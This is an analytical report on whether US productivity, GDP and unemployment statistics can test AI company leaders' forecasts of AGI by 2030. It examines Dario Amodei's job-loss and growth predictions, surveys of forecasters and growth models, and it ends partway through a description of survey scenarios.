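# Productivity and entry-level employment statistics as tests of AI insiders' AGI timelines

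## Who forecasts AGI soon, and what the economic statistics measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Insiders, meaning the leaders and employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, tend to expect it before or around 2030, and at least one of them thinks it has already arrived. Generalist forecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects, tend to expect it in the 2040s or later. Governments, universities and people choosing a first career have to act on one view or the other well before the outcome is known, so earlier evidence favouring either side would help them. Official figures on output, productivity and employment are an obvious source because they come out every month or quarter, nobody at an AI company compiles them, and some insiders have made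 forecasts about them.

### The two camps in 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told TIME in August that he expected an internal system the company would call AGI by the end of the year, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind whom Alphabet made chief scientist in August, said in October that he expected AGI in two to three years, or 2028 to 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) also cites a January 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI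 would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, a window that opens in January 2027.

The best-known generalist forecasters are the superforecasters, a label that the organisers of geopolitical forecasting tournaments in the 2010s gave to roughly the most accurate 2% of participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts from April and May 2026. The institute asked about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, their median year was 2047. The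 AI experts on the panel also gave 80%, with a median of 2050.

These years assume that AGI comes this century. If it does, the experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier. They put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2039 is roughly 20%, and their chance for 2030 must be lower.

The recent record on AI capabilities favours the insiders. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, reviews 18 months of forecasts. It found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. The largest surprise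 was in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd is not a neutral judge of these forecasts, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But the forecasting errors are large, and most are easy to check. They also suggest that the spring survey is out of date, since its respondents had not seen the autumn's results in mathematics.

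The camps disagree partly because they define AGI differently. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the Astra briefing, and also a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and proposes training a system on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it derives general relativity. A system could meet the charter's standard but fail Hassabis's test. It could also fall short of the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, which requires strength in every non-physical occupation. Brockman and the superforecasters could therefore both be right.

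A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much a question's wording can change the answer. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the later date to the time that economic deployment takes. That explanation is doubtful, because the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The paper also observes, more convincingly, that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines.

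### Why a capability forecast is not an economic forecast

Everything above, apart from the revenue figures, is a capability forecast, which predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. OpenAI makes another in *Built for broad benefit*, which says that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. Amodei's warning that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs is an economic forecast, which predicts growth, productivity or employment by a given date. National statistics can test economic forecasts directly, but they are evidence about capability forecasts only under assumptions about how AI capabilities affect the economy.

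*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) sets out those assumptions for the case of mass job loss. AI must become able to complete the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, employers must then prefer it and lay off large numbers of people, and new jobs must fail to make up for the ones lost. Someone can accept the claim about capability and still reject the conclusion, because they expect new work to appear or expect slow diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into use across firms and tasks. Tawil writes that several things slow diffusion, including the need for people to check work in law, medicine and finance, rules that protect licensed professions, the difficulty of building robots, and customers who want a human. Sceptics add that firms have to reorganise before they can use a tool that still makes odd mistakes.

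There is already some evidence of such a gap. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on real professional tasks that take a person seven hours on average. Expert judges rated the output of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as good as or better than the human professional's 83% of the time. In October, Todd wrote that large effects on GDP and employment still had not appeared, as most forecasters had expected.

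Forecasters have for years treated the arrival of AGI and its effect on economic statistics as separate questions. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound change. They gave a 3.8% chance of a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Both figures come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. Even if only AGI could cause such growth, these figures imply a less than one-in-three chance that AGI would cause it.

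More surprisingly, employees of AI companies also seem to separate AI progress from economic growth in their forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI industry staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual US economic growth of only 2.5%, half a point above the usual medium-run baseline of 2.0%. The industry sample is weak evidence about staff at the leading laboratories because it had only 27 people, some of whom may have worked for firms that build tools on other companies' models. Still, their answers fit the survey's broader finding that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast it would come.

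A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If 80% of people with an infection test positive and 10% of people without it also do, a positive test has a likelihood ratio of 8, so it multiplies the odds of infection by 8.

The industry staff and the superforecasters in that survey have the same median forecast, so growth of 2.5% in 2030 would probably be about equally likely under either group's views. It would therefore be little evidence about which group was right on AGI. The statistics are a stronger test of insiders who have forecast growth or employment far from trend.

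### What each statistic measures

Two US agencies produce the figures that matter most: the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

| Statistic | Publisher and frequency | Main source | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | BEA, quarterly | Business surveys, tax and trade records, government accounts | Two further estimates at roughly monthly intervals, then an annual update, usually in September |
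| Labour productivity | BLS, quarterly | BEA output data and hours worked, mostly from the employer survey | About a month after the first release, and again when output or hours data change |
| Total factor productivity | BLS, annually | Output, labour input and estimates of the capital stock | In later releases, as the underlying data change |
| Unemployment rate | BLS, monthly | Household survey | Seasonal adjustment once a year, going back five years |
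| Labour force participation | BLS, monthly | Household survey | As for the unemployment rate |
| Payroll employment | BLS, monthly | Employer survey | In each of the next two months, then once a year against tax records |

Real GDP is the value of the goods and services an economy produces for final use, adjusted for price changes. It is the broadest of the six measures. The first estimate for a quarter normally appears about a month after the quarter ends, before much of the source data is complete.

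Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. The headline series covers the nonfarm business sector, so it leaves out government. Productivity can rise without GDP rising, as in Tawil's example of automated checkouts. A shop replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant. If sales stay the same, output per hour quadruples, but GDP does not rise until the other three people find new work. BLS publishes each quarter's figures twice in quick succession and labels the later version "Revised", as in *Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026).

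Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain. Statisticians get it by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in labour) − (capital's share of income × growth in capital)

Suppose output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 4%, and labour receives 60% of income and capital 40%. Labour then accounts for 0.6 points of growth and capital for 1.6, which leaves TFP growth of 0.8%. Labour productivity grows by about 2%. The difference matters when companies are building data centres on a huge scale, because extra capital can raise output per hour without the economy using its inputs any better. TFP estimates are also distorted by capital that the accounts don't count, such as new processes and skills.

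The unemployment rate and the participation rate both come from the Current Population Survey, for which the Census Bureau interviews roughly 60,000 households a month for BLS. A person counts as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks (people on temporary layoff need not have looked). The labour force is everyone employed or unemployed. The participation rate, about 62%, is the labour force as a share of the civilian population aged 16 and over, excluding people in institutions such as prisons. A graduate who fails to find a first job and goes back to university without looking further has left the labour force, so she doesn't count as unemployed. A collapse in junior hiring could therefore show up partly as lower participation rather than higher unemployment.

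Payroll employment is the number of jobs on employers' books. BLS surveys about 120,000 businesses and government agencies each month, and once a year it corrects the total using the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers file. The correction can be large. In September 2025, BLS announced a preliminary estimate that the correction would lower its count for March of that year by 911,000 jobs, or about 0.6%.

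None of the six counts entry-level white-collar jobs, the subject of the boldest employment forecasts. The household survey records workers' ages and occupations, which the employer survey does not, but it includes few people in groups as narrow as programmers in their early twenties. Some economists have therefore turned to the records of private payroll processors such as ADP, which cover millions of people and include ages and job titles.

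### AI exposure scores

Researchers also estimate each occupation's AI exposure, the share of its tasks that AI can do or speed up, to decide which occupations AI should affect first. They usually start with O*NET, a Labor Department database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human raters or a language model then judge each task. One common rule counts a task as exposed if AI would at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality.

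A hypothetical paralegal's job consists of ten tasks. A general chatbot could halve the time for four of them, such as summarising a deposition. Three more, such as searching a firm's own case files, would need extra software built around the model. Neither would help with the last three, which include meeting witnesses and delivering papers to a court. The paralegal's exposure is 40% if a researcher counts only the tasks a chatbot can speed up by itself, and 70% if she assumes the extra software exists. Some researchers give half weight to the tasks that need the software, for a score of 55%.

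Choices like these affect national estimates. Tawil cites a study by researchers at OpenAI, Wharton and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that GPT-4 could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46% of workers, assuming likely future software is developed. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so ratings based on it will understate what current models can do. Tawil treats task-based estimates as an upper bound on how much of an occupation AI could automate, and a high score doesn't predict how an employer will respond. A law firm whose paralegals work twice as fast might hire fewer of them or take on cases it used to turn away.

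## What insiders say will happen to the economy before 2030

Most insiders who give a date for AGI give no figure for the economy. The main exception is Dario Amodei, who has put numbers on entry-level jobs, unemployment and growth. He has reworded these forecasts several times since May 2025, so the result of a test may depend on which version is used. Checking a forecast against official data requires a quantity, a threshold and a deadline. The conditions matter too, because strictly speaking no outcome can refute a forecast that something "could" happen.

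### Amodei's forecasts, May 2025 to June 2026

Amodei made the original forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2025. He said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. The reporters paraphrased those figures but quoted him directly on a scenario in which the economy grows at 10% a year and 20% of people have no job. They called that scenario "very possible". Amodei gave no probability for the forecast or the scenario.

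The article also says Amodei and others feared that employers would stop creating new jobs, stop replacing people who leave, and then give existing jobs to AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision. The first two steps need no layoffs, so in this scenario hiring should weaken before unemployment rises.

Some later reports add a condition to the forecast. Rude Vulture's *AI Could Eliminate Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs, Push Unemployment to 10–20%* says the losses will happen "without intervention". But in the interview it quotes, Amodei used those words for a weaker claim, that it was hard to imagine there wouldn't be "some significant job impact". The condition makes the forecast harder to refute. If Congress paid employers to keep junior staff and unemployment stayed low, Amodei could reasonably say that the intervention had worked.

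Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* restates the jobs forecast without the unemployment range. He writes that he predicted AI could "displace" half of entry-level white-collar jobs, then refers to the same jobs "being disrupted", and writes in a footnote that AI "will disrupt" half of them. The footnote is firmer because it drops the "could", but it predicts a milder outcome than displacement. Employment data would show jobs being eliminated but might not show disruption, because a disrupted job may survive with different tasks. Amodei also agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, so the absence of a signal in early 2026 does not count against his forecast.

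In the same footnote, he explains why the jobs forecast covers a longer period than his forecast for AI itself. He thought AI more capable than everyone might be one to two years away, but expected many of its effects on society to take a few years longer.

Amodei gave two sets of growth figures in January 2026, and press reports cite both. In the essay, he wrote that a "10–20% sustained annual GDP growth rate may be possible", crediting the suggestion to his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. That earlier essay described 20% growth as a dream scenario for developing countries, so the figure is a poor guide to what he expects for the United States. He gave lower figures in an interview at Davos the week before the January essay. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*, he said that growth of 5% to 10% together with 10% unemployment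 was possible.

None of these growth figures has a date. The word "sustained" also matters, because the US economy grew by about 6% in 2021 by recovering from the pandemic, so one year above 5% would be weak evidence for his claim.

A forecast from February 2026 gives dates, but for company revenue rather than national output. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei saying that a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, his phrase for AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners across most fields, could exist in one to two years. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or conceivably five, though he was sceptical of that. These estimates put the revenue between February 2028 and February 2033. He added that building data centres too early could be "ruinous", so he evidently took the uncertainty about the lag seriously.

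In May 2026 Amodei seemed to change his mind about jobs. On stage with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported this as a change of narrative. The argument is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed that total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for the cheaper power.

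Whether this saves jobs depends on demand. Suppose ten junior analysts write 100 reports a month, and AI takes over 90% of the work on each one. The ten can now write 1,000 a month. If clients want that many at the lower price, everyone keeps their job, but if they want only 200, the firm needs just two analysts.

Amodei had already made the 90% argument in January, using farm machinery as his example. He presented it as the way labour markets normally adjust, then said he would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the pattern, partly because of its speed and breadth. A graduate shut out of finance could once have tried consulting or law, which call for similar general abilities, but AI may affect all three at once. He also expected AI companies to find whatever their models did badly and train the next ones to do it, which would keep shrinking the 10% left to people. In May he repeated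 the point about speed and warned of a "big disruption", so his emphasis had changed more than his view.

Amodei stressed the danger again in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, and suggests that this may be intrinsic to a technology that replicates human cognition so broadly. "Enduring" job loss goes further than the original forecast, which a sharp but temporary rise in unemployment would have fulfilled. But the June version has no number or date, so statistics cannot test it.

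His company, Anthropic, was similarly careful. In *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), it accepts that some displacement may be unavoidable but adds "we cannot say how much". Anthropic's summary page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which has the same title as the essay, lists the three cases the framework covers: unemployment of roughly 5%, of 10%, and at an unprecedented level. These are contingencies, and Anthropic does not say which it expects.

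Amodei's critics have suggested explanations for these shifts other than new evidence. Lichtenberg noted in May that Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and faced difficult regulation, which made optimism useful. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a Chinese report, cites Business Insider's view that Amodei and Sam Altman had begun to stress productivity over job losses as their companies prepared to go public. That explanation doesn't fit the June essay well, because AmodeiFn went back to warning about jobs during those preparations. Alarming predictions can also be good for business, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the January essay doubled as marketing.

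### When "one to five years" ends

If the count restarts each time Amodei repeats his prediction of "one to five years", the deadline keeps moving back. Counted from May 2025, the period runs from May 2026 to May 2030. According to Kahn, Amodei repeated the prediction on stage at Davos in January 2026, and most readers would have started counting from then, which moves the end to January 2031. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) appeared on 25 November 2026, so anyone who took the headline at face value would wait until November 2031.

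May 2030 is the fairest deadline, because the January essay describes the forecast as one Amodei made in 2025. Statistics could confirm the forecast in 2028 or 2029, but strictly they could not refute it until June 2030, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics would normally publish the unemployment rate for May. In practice, people could judge the forecast sooner, because if unemployment were 4% in December 2029, very few would expect it to reach 10% within five months.

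Early in 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months, a deadline that has now passed. Kahn judged in January 2026 that this was largely true inside Anthropic, but that AI wrote about 20–40% of the code in most other businesses. So the capability arrived roughly when Amodei said it would, but most other businesses were slower to use it. If the same thing happens with entry-level work in general, Amodei could be right about what AI can do and still be wrong about how soon it will affect jobs.

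### Other insiders

The dates that Demis Hassabis and Altman have given for AGI are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Altman has also written about the economy, but in terms that no statistic could contradict. In a September 2024 essay quoted by Axios, he wrote that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity "unimaginable".

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2025 that his company and others would probably have AI that year that could do the work of a mid-level engineer. He expected this to eventually reduce the need for human programmers, but did not say when.

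The AI industry staff who answered the economic survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues had a median growth forecast of 2.5%, which is hard to reconcile with AI replacing most workers. This casts doubt on the claim in TIME's opinion piece *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* that imminent mass unemployment is the near-consensus view among insiders at the top AI companies.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, has made a forecast that contrasts with Amodei's. He wrote in July 2026 that he had found no material effect of AI on US unemployment and did not expect AI to make the rate noticeably higher a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*). They could both be right, since the period Amodei's forecast covers ends almost three years after McCrory's.

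Economists working with Anthropic have also calculated what would have to happen for numbers like Amodei's to come true. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions about how much AI can do and how widely people use it. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, it is 32% higher, growth has reached 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive workers here are people in management, professional, sales and office jobs, who make up 62.2% of the workforce, so overall unemployment would be a little above 10%.

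Only the extreme scenario, which assumes that AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, comes near Amodei's figures for growth and unemployment. Korinek and colleagues call their scenarios "not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. Some of the economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. The model may also understate unemployment, because it leaves out the further job losses caused when people who lose their jobs spend less. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, which leaves about two years of data before 2030 to tell them apart.

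Korinek and colleagues compare the extreme scenario with *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former insider who left OpenAI in 2024, and co-authors. In its narrative, AI throws the job market for junior software engineers into turmoil by late 2026, but its central forecasts are about AI capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research.

The table sets out the statements that come closest to an economic forecast.

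| Speaker and date | Quantity | Threshold | Deadline | Condition or hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Entry-level white-collar jobs | Half gone | May 2030 | "Could" |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment rate | 10–20% | May 2030 | "Could"; later reports add "without intervention" |
| Amodei, January 2026, essay | GDP growth | 10–20% a year, sustained | None | "May be possible" |
| Amodei, January 2026, Davos | GDP growth and unemployment together | 5–10% growth, 10% unemployment | None | Possible |
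| Amodei, February 2026 | AI revenue | Trillions of dollars | February 2033 at the latest | Follows the "country of geniuses" |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Lasting job loss | "Significant" | None | "Decent possibility" |
| McCrory, July 2026 | Unemployment rate | Not noticeably higher | July 2027 | Counts only the effect of AI |

Amodei's unemployment forecast of May 2025 is the only one that gives an official statistic, a number and a date. McCrory's is nearly as good, but to test it someone would have to decide how much of any rise in unemployment was due to AI. McCrory could still be right if a recession took the unemployment rate to 6% by July 2027.

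### How many jobs are at stake

Amodei has not said exactly which jobs he counts as entry-level and white-collar. A rough estimate can start from the 62.2% of workers who are in cognitive occupations. About 163 million Americans are in work, out of a labour force of about 170 million, so roughly 101 million people work in these occupations.

A narrow definition of entry-level workers counts only those in the first five years of their careers. If a career lasts 40 years and workers are spread evenly across it, that is one in eight, or 12.7 million people. A wider definition adds office and administrative support staff of any age, such as data entry clerks and customer service agents, because those jobs usually don't require experience. Roughly 15 million of these 17 million or so staff are past their first five years, so including them brings the total to about 27.6 million.

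| | First five years of a career | Plus office support staff of any age |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level white-collar jobs | 12.7 million | 27.6 million |
| Half of them | 6.3 million | 13.8 million |
| Unemployment rate if nobody finds other work | 7.9% | 12.3% |
| Unemployment rate if half find other work | 6.1% | 8.3% |

These rates start from the 4.2% Lichtenberg gives for June 2026. They assume that everyone without a job keeps looking for one and that the losses don't spread to the rest of the economy. The job counts are probably too high, because official statistics count teachers as professionals and shop cashiers as sales staff, and few people would call a cashier white-collar.

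Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would not by itself bring unemployment to 10% on the narrow definition, and would do so on the wider definition only if most of the people affected failed to find other work. For unemployment to reach 20%, the upper end of Amodei's range, about 27 million more people would have to be unemployed, which is nearly as many as hold entry-level jobs on the wider definition. Senior staff would therefore have to lose their jobs too, or spending would have to fall enough to put people in other occupations out of work.

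One part of his forecast could also prove right and the other wrong. An unemployment rate of 7% in May 2030 would refute the 10–20% range, but half of the early-career jobs might still have disappeared. Only data that separate workers by age and occupation could show whether they had.

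## Whether rapid AI progress implies rapid economic growth by 2030

Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). An extra 0.1 points would be too small to distinguish from revisions to GDP, while an extra 30 would be obvious. Amodei's figures fall in between, with 5–10% growth in one version and 10–20% in another. The low estimates add up the savings from using AI on individual tasks, while the high ones come from models in which AI also does research or replaces workers altogether.

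### Adding up savings on tasks

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how improvements in one part of an economy add up to a gain for the whole. For small improvements:

TFP gain = share of GDP that comes from the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

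If bookkeeping is 2% of GDP and software makes it 25% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer inputs, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.5%.

The economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists the inputs to this estimate and a dozen others. It reports that Acemoglu assumed AI could help with 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. On each of these tasks, firms would save 27% of the labour cost, and because labour is about 57% of the total cost, the total saving is 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. These figures are from the April 2024 version. Acemoglu thought even they might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, where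 a good decision depends on context, brought the ten-year gain below 0.53%.

AI progress has since made most of these inputs outdated. The 20% is based on ratings of what GPT-4 could do. The 23% comes from a study of whether automating visual checks with computer vision would be profitable at the development costs of the time, and a firm that rents a general-purpose model faces quite different costs. The 27% is an average from two experiments, on customer service and on writing, with models older than GPT-4. In both, AI helped a person do a task, whereas agents can now often do the whole task.

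The argument about hard tasks has held up better. GPT-5.4's 83% score on GDPval shows that models can do long professional tasks well, but the benchmark gives them the files and instructions they need, while an employee often has to work out what the task is and whom to ask about it. Acemoglu's ten-year horizon may also be about right, since higher benchmark scores don't make firms reorganise faster.

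Other economists have used the same method with different inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, which covers about 40% of GDP. It keeps Acemoglu's 23% share, so AI affects roughly 10% of GDP, and assumes labour cost savings rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. It estimates a 1.5% gain by 2035, twice Acemoglu's, with a peak contribution of 0.2 points in 2032. Economists at the OECD estimate a gain of 0.25–0.6 points of TFP growth a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence on each input differently and got 0.68 points, nearly ten times his estimate.

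More aggressive assumptions give a still larger gain. Suppose AI can help with half of all tasks, firms automate four-fifths of those, and they save half of the labour cost. AI then affects 40% of tasks and cuts their total cost by 28.5%, which raises TFP by 11.4%. That is about 1.1 points a year over ten years, or 2.7 points a year if it all happened in the four years to the end of 2030, which would more than double the usual rate of GDP growth. The speed of adoption therefore matters as much for a 2030 test as the eventual size of the gain.

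*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects, more basically, that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ones. His formula counts only gains in work that people already do, so it omits new products, as well as discoveries that make everything else more productive. This is a fair criticism of the scope of Acemoglu's paper, but it matters less for the period before 2030, because a drug or battery that AI helps to invent in 2027 is unlikely to add much to GDP within three years.

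### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Hulten's theorem approximates the effects of small changes, and AGI would be a large one. When AI makes some tasks extremely cheap, the remaining tasks can still slow the whole process. A drug company that could design molecules in an afternoon would still have to wait years for clinical trials. According to the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Chad Jones asked in a talk whether such bottlenecks "sharply limit" the chance of faster growth over the next two decades.

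One simple way to model a bottleneck is to treat output as the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task:

output = 1 ÷ (average across tasks of 1 ÷ amount of the task done)

Average speed works the same way. A driver covers two equal stretches of road at 60 km/h. If she could cross the first stretch instantly, the journey would take half as long and her average speed would be 120 km/h. She could not average more than that without speeding up on the second stretch.

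Suppose the economy does one unit of every task, and AI then makes half the tasks free, so that people can have as much of them as they like. For those tasks, 1 ÷ amount falls to zero. For the others, it stays at 1, provided the labour and capital going into them do not change. The average across all tasks falls from 1 to a half, so output only doubles, and this gain happens once.

A doubling over three years would still mean very fast growth, at 26% a year. Over ten years, it would mean 7.2% a year. The table gives the same calculation for other shares.

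| Share of tasks that become free | Output compared with before | Annual growth over three years | Annual growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 1.33 times | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 2 times | 26.0% | 7.2% |
| 75% | 4 times | 58.7% | 14.9% |
| 90% | 10 times | 115% | 25.9% |

These rates come on top of whatever growth the economy would have had anyway. With 2% from other sources, reaching 10% a year for three years would require AI to make output free on about a fifth of tasks, weighted by cost, or to double it on about two-fifths of them. So bottlenecks don't rule out Amodei's growth figures, but they mean that growth would fall back once firms had absorbed the change, unless AI kept moving into new tasks. This makes "sustained" growth of 10–20% much harder to achieve than a few years of it.

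The answer depends heavily on how well more of one task makes up for too little of another, and the choice of the harmonic mean sets this. If tasks could not substitute for each other at all, as with left and right shoes, doing far more of half of them would add nothing to output. If they could substitute more easily than the harmonic mean implies, output would more than double.

The other assumption is that inputs to the remaining tasks stay fixed. If everyone whose work became free moved to those tasks and was just as productive there, the amount of work done on them would double as well, and output would quadruple. Much of that movement could happen over twenty years, but most of it could not happen by 2030, because a redundant paralegal needs years of training to become a nurse or an electrician. The fixed-input version is therefore the better guide to the test period.

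### What models of explosive growth add

Models of explosive growth remove the bottleneck in one of two ways, or both. Some assume that AI, with robots, can eventually substitute for all human labour. No task then has to wait for a person, and building more machines also adds workers. Normally, adding machines without adding people brings diminishing returns. Without that limit, the growth rate is roughly the share of output reinvested, times the yearly output per dollar of machines, minus the share of machines that wears out each year. If people reinvested 30% of output, each dollar of machines produced a dollar of output a year, and 10% of the machines wore out each year, the economy would grow by 20% a year for as long as those conditions lasted.

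In other models, AI automates research. Ideas tend to get harder to find, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but the number of AI researchers would grow with the supply of computing power. Better ideas would raise output, some of that output would pay for more computers, and the computers would produce more ideas. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed such models and found that growth can keep accelerating when AI automates both production and research, according to the summary in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

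In Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model of an economy that automates all work within 20 years, growth reaches about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%. In GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI, world output is growing by 30% a year by 2035 under the default settings. GATE's results depend heavily on its settings. Growth can pass 20% when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, but in another result it is 12% with 40% of tasks automated.

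GATE's investment figures are also a reason to distrust its timing. In the model, optimal AI investment in 2025 was about $25 trillion, while five of the largest US technology companies together spent $448 billion on all capital investment that year. GATE assumes a single planner who knows the payoff and invests for everyone's benefit, whereas real investors are unsure of the payoff and cannot buy chips and power stations that nobody has built. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that adding investor uncertainty, labour market frictions and underinvestment in research slowed growth less than Epoch's researchers expected. They concluded that nobody should be very confident that explosive growth will happen, or that it won't. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years.

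Double-digit growth has some historical precedent, but little that applies to the United States. In *The Great Inflection*, a debate in Asterisk between the researchers Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, Besiroglu pointed to China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea, which all had periods of growth above 10%. Clancy accepted that large accelerations had happened before. But the East Asian economies were catching up, and could import machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. Their growth shows that a society can build and reorganise at that speed when it knows what to build. An economy at the technological frontier, such as the United States, would need AI to supply the new methods as well.

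Even if the models are right, their fastest growth tends to come after 2030. GATE's 30% growth figure is for 2035, and Korinek and Suh's baseline takes 20 years to reach full automation. In their faster scenario, full automation takes five years and output doubles every four years, but this would show up in the statistics by 2030 only if automation were already well under way. Slow growth in 2029 would therefore be evidence against the fastest scenarios but little evidence against the central ones.

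### What forecasters expect if AI progress is rapid

The models give a range too wide to test anyone's timeline, so forecasts from informed people who have weighed them are useful. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey that found a median growth forecast of 2.5% among both AI industry staff and superforecasters, also asked what would happen if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

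Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere a person can.
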